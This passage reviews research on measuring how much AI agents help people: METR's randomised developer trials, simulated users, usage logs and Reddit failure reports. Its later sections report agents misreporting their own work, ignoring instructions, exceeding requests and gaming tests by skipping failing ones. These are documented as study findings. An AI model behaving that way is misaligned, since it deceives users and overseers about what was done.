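Simulated users don't always make agents look better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 τ-bench shopping tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Some of this is a statistical effect, because the researchers grouped the tasks by only five simulated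 runs each, and extreme results tend to move toward the average when repeated. Each group also had only three tasks.

The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Success also varied among real customers. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of requests from American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those from speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that would not show up in tests with a single simulated customer.

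Simulated users can also spoil a test without changing its score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number. The agent may then complete the task and get full credit, although the task was meant to test whether it would ask for the number.

Simulations may still be good enough to rank models. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did. SimulatorArena covered only maths tutoring and document writing.

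It is hard to say which way simulation biases the split-instruction experiment. Laban and colleagues think it understates the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every fact and never changes its mind. But their user also never objects to a wrong answer. A person who knew that snowballs melt might point this out as soon as the model answered "three hours", giving it a better chance to recover.

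## Randomised trials of people working with AI for hours

Someone who works with an AI model can catch its mistakes, but checking and correcting take time. Randomised trials can measure whether AI saves more time than this takes. Researchers randomly assign which tasks allow AI, or which model each person gets, so a large difference in the results probably comes from the AI rather than the people or the tasks. The effect, called uplift, is the change in a person's speed or output from using AI, or from using one model instead of another.

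### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known trial is now dated because it tested models from early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks in large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

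Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other work they already wanted to do, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can increase with AI even if developers get no more done, for example when the code is longer but does the same thing. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the coin flip and measuring how long they took.

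When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens. METR defined the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI barred) − 1

so a positive number means that AI made the work slower. The estimate was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and METR's estimate corrects for this.

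Strictly, 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the recordings METR examined, developers chose not to use AI on about one in six of the tasks that allowed it. They rarely used AI when it was not allowed, with three instances in 54 recordings.

### The gap between believed and measured speed

Nearly everyone had expected AI to save time. The table compares their expectations with the result for an example task that takes an hour without AI.

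| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and their view barely changed after hours of using it.

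One likely reason people misjudge how much time AI saves them is that nobody does the same task both with and without it, so ordinary work gives them little chance to correct a mistaken belief. They may also mistake less effort for less time. Some developers said that working with AI felt easier, although others noticed no difference. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited, reviewed the AI's output and were idle somewhat more often. An hour spent this way may feel shorter, though the trial didn't test this.

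People can also have good reasons to use a tool that doesn't save time. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this. Still, if a manager had asked these developers how much time AI was saving, they would have reported a saving when AI had actually slowed them down.

### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

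Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was the over-optimism, which may have led people to use AI where it didn't help. The others were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and knowledge about the code that nobody had written down.

The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. Someone who has worked on such a project for years may already know exactly what to change. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed the developers down more on types of task they knew well, and it seemed more useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically during version control) for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

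The unwritten knowledge is like the missing facts in the couple's tax file. One developer knew that a line of code had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case. The model didn't have this information, and the developer found it very hard to provide this kind of context.

Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the labelled recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. On a 71-minute task, that would total about nine minutes, close to the 11 minutes by which the task overran, although AI also saved some time on coding and research.

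These explanations are tentative, because the trial was too small to test 20 of them separately.

The slowdown was similar for the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before and for those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. This is evidence against the common objection that AI slowed the developers down because they didn't know how to use the tools. There is very little evidence on longer practice. At first, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI had made that person about 25% faster. A second developer later said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and the estimated effect for the two together was about zero.

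Recruitment may also have affected the result, because having to give up AI on about half their tasks could have put off the people who used it best. One participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study for this reason. Several also said the experiment had led them to overuse AI. The slowdown was smaller among developers who reported doing more within each task when they had AI, such as adding tests they would otherwise have skipped, which is evidence against this extra work as the cause.

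The slowdown seems real for these developers and tools, but it doesn't generalise far. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might help even in mature projects.

The trial's tasks were also fairly short, taking two hours on average, and participants said they were smaller than their usual ones. Smaller, clearer tasks may suit AI, but may suit an expert just as well. Either way, the trial gives little direct evidence about delegating a whole afternoon's work to an agent.

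### The February 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR kept much the same design, but it paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated "speedup" of −18% for returning developers and −4% for new ones. Negative values here mean that tasks took less time with AI.

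| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% also comes from comparing all 16 original developers with the ten who returned, who may have differed from the rest.

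People have misread these results in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". This is probably a misreading of −18% as another slowdown of about the same size. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, when METR considered the data unreliable. The arithmetic in those posts is also slightly wrong, because a developer who spends 18% less time on every task can finish about 22% more tasks per hour.

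### The developers and tasks that went missing

By late 2025, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. One participant told METR that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and were paid for them. The lower pay probably contributed, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. If the developers who refused were the ones AI helped most, the trial understated the average time saved.

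Between 30% and 50% of participating developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. This also biases the estimated time saving downwards, and the bias could be large. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. METR's statistical method averages proportional changes, so it would give a saving of about 21%. If the developer withheld the tenth task from the trial, both calculations would show no saving.

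Some developers didn't finish tasks they had submitted when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned this way. If developers mostly gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was, which would again understate the time AI saved.

Running agents in parallel could bias the estimate either way, because developers often started an unrelated task while an agent worked. Counting the agent's whole run as working time makes AI look slower than it was. If developers count only the minutes they spent writing prompts, they may leave out time lost switching between tasks, which makes AI look faster. METR considers these developers' reported times unreliable and doesn't say which error was more common.

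Time saved can also differ from value gained. Some developers said that AI changed which tasks they attempted, or how much documentation and testing they did. If AI does a ten-hour job in one hour, but nobody would have spent ten hours on it without AI, the person hasn't gained nine hours. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

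A reanalysis of the public data suggests how much the missing work could change the result. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made this difference larger. The highest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%.

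TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half resembled the most favourable part of the data. That raised the overall speedup to 20%. The calculation is rough, and the missing tasks, like the one that would take 20 hours by hand, could be far more favourable than any in the data. But if the missing tasks resembled those in the trial, the selection effects probably didn't hide a several-fold speedup.

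METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The selection effects seemed to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority probably includes the most active users of AI, whose results would be especially useful for judging what agents can do.

Randomising people instead of tasks wouldn't solve the problem. Nobody would have a reason to withhold particular tasks if each person used AI for all of their tasks or for none, but even more people might refuse to take part, because those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up completely. The 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, who had run such studies in fields from cybersecurity to education, said that outside influences are hard to keep out of a real workplace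 and that AI systems and users' skills change quickly. Because of these changes, a trial can be out of date by the time its results appear.

### Comparing two models on the same task

Trials can avoid asking people to work without AI by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design from November. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model).

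Each participant had eight hours of active time, which is time spent attending to the work and excludes time when the agent runs alone. This design removes several of the follow-up's problems. Participants can't withhold tasks because the researchers choose them, and they have less reason to refuse when both groups get a capable model. What people do while an agent is running also matters less, because only active time counts.

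People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Unlike most benchmark results, this measure accounts for the person's effort in directing the model and dealing with its mistakes.

The 1.8 figure compares how long the two groups took to reach the same result, not how fast their final scripts ran. If the script first took 60 minutes to run and the Opus 4.6 group cut that to 20 in eight hours, the Fable 5 group would have needed 4.4 hours to do the same. The speedup in human time would be 1.8 whether the Fable 5 group's final script took 19 minutes to run or five. When further improvements are hard to find, a slightly better result can take much more working time.

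Comparing two models also doesn't show how much either one helps relative to working without AI. The ratio between the two could be 1.8 whether the older model saved a lot of time or none. Measuring how much the people contributed would require comparing these results with those of the same models working alone on the script.

The most serious limitation is that there was only one task. The result doesn't show whether Fable 5 is also faster for debugging, data analysis or tax work, and adding participants would only make the estimate for this script more precise. Speeding up a script is also unusually easy to check, since a person or an agent can time it after each change. In METR's first trial, AI helped less with work that developers knew well, so an assigned task may show more uplift than people get on their own long-running projects.

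The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests rotating engineers through about 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour on average, at a cost of around $10,000 per model. METR published its own pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. The pilot's result is best treated as a promising test of the method, not yet as a general estimate of how much better Fable 5 is.

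### Better models without more merged code

People who finish one task faster may not finish more work overall. Hua (2026) studied this in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* using a natural experiment, in which an outside event replaces random assignment. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

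Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

This is weak evidence against METR's result, because the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their changes merged within a week. Merging also rarely involved another person's judgment. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the people who wrote them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. METR's maintainers, by contrast, rejected roughly half of the patches that passed automated tests.

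Developers may also have made up for the weaker model by working longer on each change or choosing easier ones. GitHub doesn't record working hours, so Hua's data could look much the same even if Fable 5 had saved a lot of time. Once access returned, only 26.9% of the group's changes named Fable 5, which dilutes any effect of the model.

Hua's output figures are harder to reconcile with a large speedup. They come from six upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families, in which the newer model usually scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Developers who switched to the new model had 2.4% more changes merged per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). If the new models had made all coding 1.8 times as fast, and developers had spent the time saved on more changes of the same kind, the increase would have been far larger.

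But the upgrades were not randomised, since developers chose whether to switch, and Hua compared only one week before with one week after. The developers may also have used any time they saved to make larger changes or to do something other than coding. Or coding speed may not have been what limited their output. In that case, a new model could be better at individual tasks and still have little effect on how much people finish in a week.

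### Trials outside software

Selection is less of a problem when AI is an optional extra. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised experiment in a university course. Teaching assistants graded homework as usual, and for some submissions they then received AI-drafted feedback that they could use or ignore. All 11 assistants with grading duties joined. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a similar experiment that randomised 34,340 preprints and sent AI feedback to the authors in the treatment group. The researchers could then check whether authors revised their papers, without relying on anyone's opinion of the feedback.

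In both designs, AI helps with one step of a job and a person does the rest. Laboratory biology comes closer to long work with an objective result, because an experiment either succeeds or fails. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, people with no laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks with or without access to mid-2025 language models. The models didn't appear to have a large effect, although the trial was too small to estimate it precisely.

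About 6% of participants succeeded at all three core tasks, while success rates on individual tasks were closer to 50%. Active Site attributes the low rate to difficult tasks, a short timeframe and the participants' inexperience, so the result may not apply to trained biologists.

A low completion rate also makes uplift hard to detect. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 100 people in each group would probably miss that rise, even though AI had doubled the share of people who finished the long job.

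## Logs of agents in everyday use

Usage logs record what people were doing anyway, so researchers don't have to persuade them to give up their usual tools or take on an assigned task, as they would in a randomised trial. A log typically contains the user's messages, the agent's replies and actions, and the time of each. Researchers can use it to work out how long people let an agent run, when they interrupted it and how often they corrected it. If the log links to a project's code history, researchers can also see how much of the agent's work the user kept. But logs have no control group, so they can't directly show how the same work would have gone without AI.

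### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Most of its findings about supervision come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The paper measures turns, which start when the agent begins work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months, but the longest turns had grown. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. That is plausible, but a long turn isn't necessarily successful.

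These durations aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people. Run time is also a poor measure of how much work an agent did. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which agents built 11 features of an iPhone app, one after another. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that sessions with many messages are ambiguous too, since they can come from someone who relies heavily on a tool or someone who is struggling with it.

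Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, about 80% of interactive session time was spent waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) instead describes the 80% as a share of session delays, which would be less time.

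Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. This could help explain why Hua found little increase in merged code when developers switched to better models. But Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

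### Why experienced users interrupt more

Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran entirely on automatic approval. By 750 sessions, over 40% did. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

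Experienced users may interrupt agents more often because agents do worse at the work these users give them. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input, but it favors the explanation that they supervise differently. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

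The rise in automatic approval supports the second explanation, because people who were losing confidence in the agent would probably not give it more freedom. The reasons for interrupting also count against treating every interruption as a failure. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

- In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.
- In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.
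- In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.
- In another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the result.
- In 5%, the user changed the requirements.

The largest category of interruptions combines the agent's mistakes with facts the user forgot to mention, so the interruption rate isn't an error rate. Figures from Anthropic's own staff show why it should also be reported with a measure of outcomes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and both the models and the staff's habits may have changed during that period.

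The comparison between new and experienced users also has survivorship bias, because the experienced group leaves out people who quit. The comparison covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five sessions a day. People who found the agent unreliable would probably have stopped well before then. Some of the apparent growth in trust may therefore come from the loss of users who never trusted the agent.

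### Corrections and surviving code

Independent researchers can study sessions that developers choose to publish. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code projects for *SWE-chat* (2026). The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project.

Users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back on its work in 50.2% of their prompts. Most pushback came after the agent finished a turn, when users corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

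In one study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it. The two studies cover different users and periods and may count questions differently, so it is unclear how often coding agents ask when they should.

Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agents' code people kept by replaying each edit and comparing the result with the commit. They could do this reliably for 47.7% of sessions. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived. People deleted about 30%, and agents overwrote most of the rest. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form.

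The survival rate was 44.3% in the dataset's April release and had risen by September. Agents may have improved, but the increase could also come partly from new users and tools, since the dataset grew from 205 projects to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

The share of agent-written code that people keep doesn't necessarily reflect its quality. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, people kept 65.0% of what the agents produced, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. But a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the almost entirely agent-written commits, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones. People may have kept more of the agents' code because they checked it less.

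### What users complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the complaints more closely. Its 20,574 sessions include 5,785 from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer's response showed that the agent had departed from the developer's instructions or intentions. A second pass removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. The table shows the most common problems in code editors and in command-line tools such as Claude Code. An episode can involve more than one problem.

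| Problem | Code editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical situation | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Many of these problems would not show up in a benchmark that only tests the finished code, because the code could be sound even when the agent did not do what the developer asked. One developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Others asked agents to mark tasks as done only after approval, and the agents ignored the instruction.

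About 90% of the episodes required extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust but did no damage to the project. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting work not yet saved to the project's history. After a session with at least one problem, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some projects may be harder for agents, but someone who keeps delegating work on them still has to deal with the repeated failures.

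Complaint rates depend heavily on how a study defines a complaint. Tang and colleagues found about five complaint episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues counted pushback after roughly 46 of every 100 prompts. Tang and colleagues required stronger evidence and counted a problem once even if the user complained about it several times.

The study counted an episode only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent, so it would usually leave out mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone commented. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% were resolved only after the developer pushed back, and agents corrected themselves in 3%. Given how episodes were selected, these figures don't show that agents can't fix their own mistakes.

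### METR's estimate of time saved

Logs can also provide a rough estimate of time savings without anyone having to work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, METR calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

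To estimate the time spent with AI, METR added up the 10-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was using several agents. For the time without AI, GPT-5 read a shortened transcript, identified which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. Rejected work and setting up agents counted as zero.

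The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR considers them a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became.

The model probably overestimated how long the work would take by hand. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by people. They usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, but most of the model's were higher. The model also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It rated each transcript separately, so it could count a failed attempt and the later retry as two finished tasks. Several staff members estimated how much time AI had saved them over whole days, and all their figures were below the method's central estimates. Developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their own time savings, so even these lower figures may be too high.

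The time spent with AI is also uncertain. The method counts 10 minutes for a single message, whether the person took five seconds to type it or spent half an hour afterward reading the agent's code.

One staff member said they would never have done the equivalent of 3.5 out of eight sets of code changes by hand. Those changes made up about 47% of the estimated time that person's work would have taken without AI. Suppose AI does ten hours' worth of work in two hours, a factor of 5. If 47% of that work had no value and the person would otherwise have skipped it, the two hours replaced only 5.3 hours of useful work, a factor of about 2.7.

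People also don't spend the whole day using Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher works four times as fast during four hours of coding but no faster during four hours of meetings. Without AI, the same eight-hour day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times.

The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once on active days, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. In METR's first trial, developers worked on one task at a time, so the trial could have missed savings from running agents in parallel. For this reason, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists transcript analysis among the alternatives METR is exploring. But seven people are too few to show whether parallel agents caused the higher factor, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable.

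Epoch AI adapted the method to code that 41 core contributors merged into the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. On 8.2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the merged code would have taken an experienced engineer at least 24 hours without AI, up from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025. The estimated hours are also an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Three language models made the estimates, and for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

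### Work that never reaches the logs

People mostly give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete, so a high success rate in the logs doesn't show how agents would do on the tasks people kept for themselves. For example, the couple with the tax papers might use an agent only to add up receipts. Their log could then show a perfect record even if the agent would have missed the deadline on their flat. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

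Logs can also omit abandoned work. In SWE-chat, a log becomes public only when a developer commits it with the code, so a session whose output the developer threw away may never enter the dataset. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Nobody knows how many abandoned sessions are missing, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if they made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

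A company that runs the agent can see abandoned sessions, but it has to decide what counts as success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When users had at least an intermediate understanding of the task, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28–33% were verified successes, meaning that they achieved the user's goal and left firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. The successes that were not verified include partial ones and complete ones that left no such evidence, so neither figure is the rate at which agents finished the job.

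Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions. When they ran into trouble, they gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A dataset that leaves out abandoned sessions would therefore miss more of the novices' failures than of other users'.

Even a complete session log ends before some errors come to light. Anthropic can't see whether people later use or discard the code, and code that passes a test can still have a bug that a customer finds a month later. Developers may also fix small mistakes by hand without telling the agent, as Tang and colleagues point out, and some failures go unnoticed. Code history can show some of what the logs miss. According to PyTorchKR, people at Anthropic deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one company's code, and bad code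 can stay in place for a long time.

Much of this evidence comes from the company that sells the agent. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary, and outsiders can't check the company's private logs. Its studies include unflattering figures, such as the low rate of verified success, but the company chooses which questions to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot earlier in the year, three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed the aggregate results, while Anthropic collected the data.

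## User diaries, forum reports and recall surveys

A log can show that a user interrupted an agent without showing what the user expected it to do. To find that out, researchers need the user's own account, which they can get from diaries, forum posts or surveys. A diary kept during the work captures details before people forget them, but it takes effort to keep. Forum posts are plentiful, but people mostly post about experiences that annoyed or impressed them. Surveys reach people who would never post, but they depend on memory.

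### Accounts written during the work

Formal diary studies of people delegating long jobs to agents are very rare. Most diary research on AI is about conversation. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a two-week study of emotional support from AI, people answered 12 questions within a few hours of each conversation. Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) spent four days logging which of several AI models they used and why. Those in *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) spent a week on a social network populated by AI. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients wrote 587 entries over four weeks about asking language models health questions. They averaged about 23 entries each, so some people will keep such a diary for a month.

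Surveys of agent users usually question each person once, so they don't fill this gap. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) reports one such survey about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. The paper notes that a single survey may not capture how attitudes change with experience, and recommends studies that follow users over time.

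One developer in METR's first trial wrote diary-like reports on what the work was like. He was the only active maintainer of a project with over a million lines of code that imitates much of a web browser. He worked through 19 items in about 31 hours over several weekends in 2025, with AI allowed on nine of them. When he asked the agent for large numbers of tests, it didn't follow the project's conventions, despite many examples in neighbouring folders. After he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go badly wrong. He then had to start a new session and paste the instructions back in.

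The work had felt faster with AI. When he reread his reports, he noticed how much time he had lost to the agent's missteps, and METR's finding of a slowdown no longer seemed very surprising. He already knew about that finding when he reread them, which may have affected what he noticed. One batch of tests he did with AI took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the hour he had planned, but he also misjudged some of the tasks he did by hand, so his planned times don't show that AI slowed him down.

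Most first-person accounts are written after the work is done. *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project* (Blake, 2026) describes just over a month of work with much newer models. OpenAI's Astra did most of the planning and reviewing, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, and Blake read every change before accepting it. By the end, he had rebuilt all but one real feature of the previous version and added many new ones.

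The agents usually handled the ordinary case well but went wrong on unusual ones, such as time zones or a network connection that drops halfway through. Their code passed the tests they had written for it, so Blake had to judge whether those tests were good enough. The agents also kept adding options and helper functions. Each addition was reasonable on its own, but together they made the code bulkier, and he eventually wrote "keep this as small as possible" into nearly every task. A benchmark that grades one change at a time could easily miss this.

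Blake says his gut feeling is that he was spending far less time on reviews and fixes than before, but he took no measurements. He had also changed his tools and his way of working, and was rebuilding something he had already designed. His account is good evidence of what went wrong but not of how much time he saved.

### What people report on forums

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest collection of users' accounts for *Babysitting AI Agents*. It contains 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent doesn't behave as the user expected, even if the task gets done.

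The researchers read posts until they had 120 that described a failure, and sorted these into types. They then had GPT-5.1 search larger samples for types they had missed, which added six, for a total of 23 types in seven groups. A classifier based on the same model then went through all the posts and found 6,623 separate failures in 4,367 of them.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common type in the group |
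|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%) |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding too certain (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (single type) |
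| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | (single type) |

Four types make up half of the reported failures: continuing without making progress, ignoring an instruction, departing from the agreed plan (11.5%), and misreporting what the agent had done. In one report, an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In another, a user found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Deceptive optimisation means appearing to succeed without achieving what the user wanted. For example, an agent told to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped.

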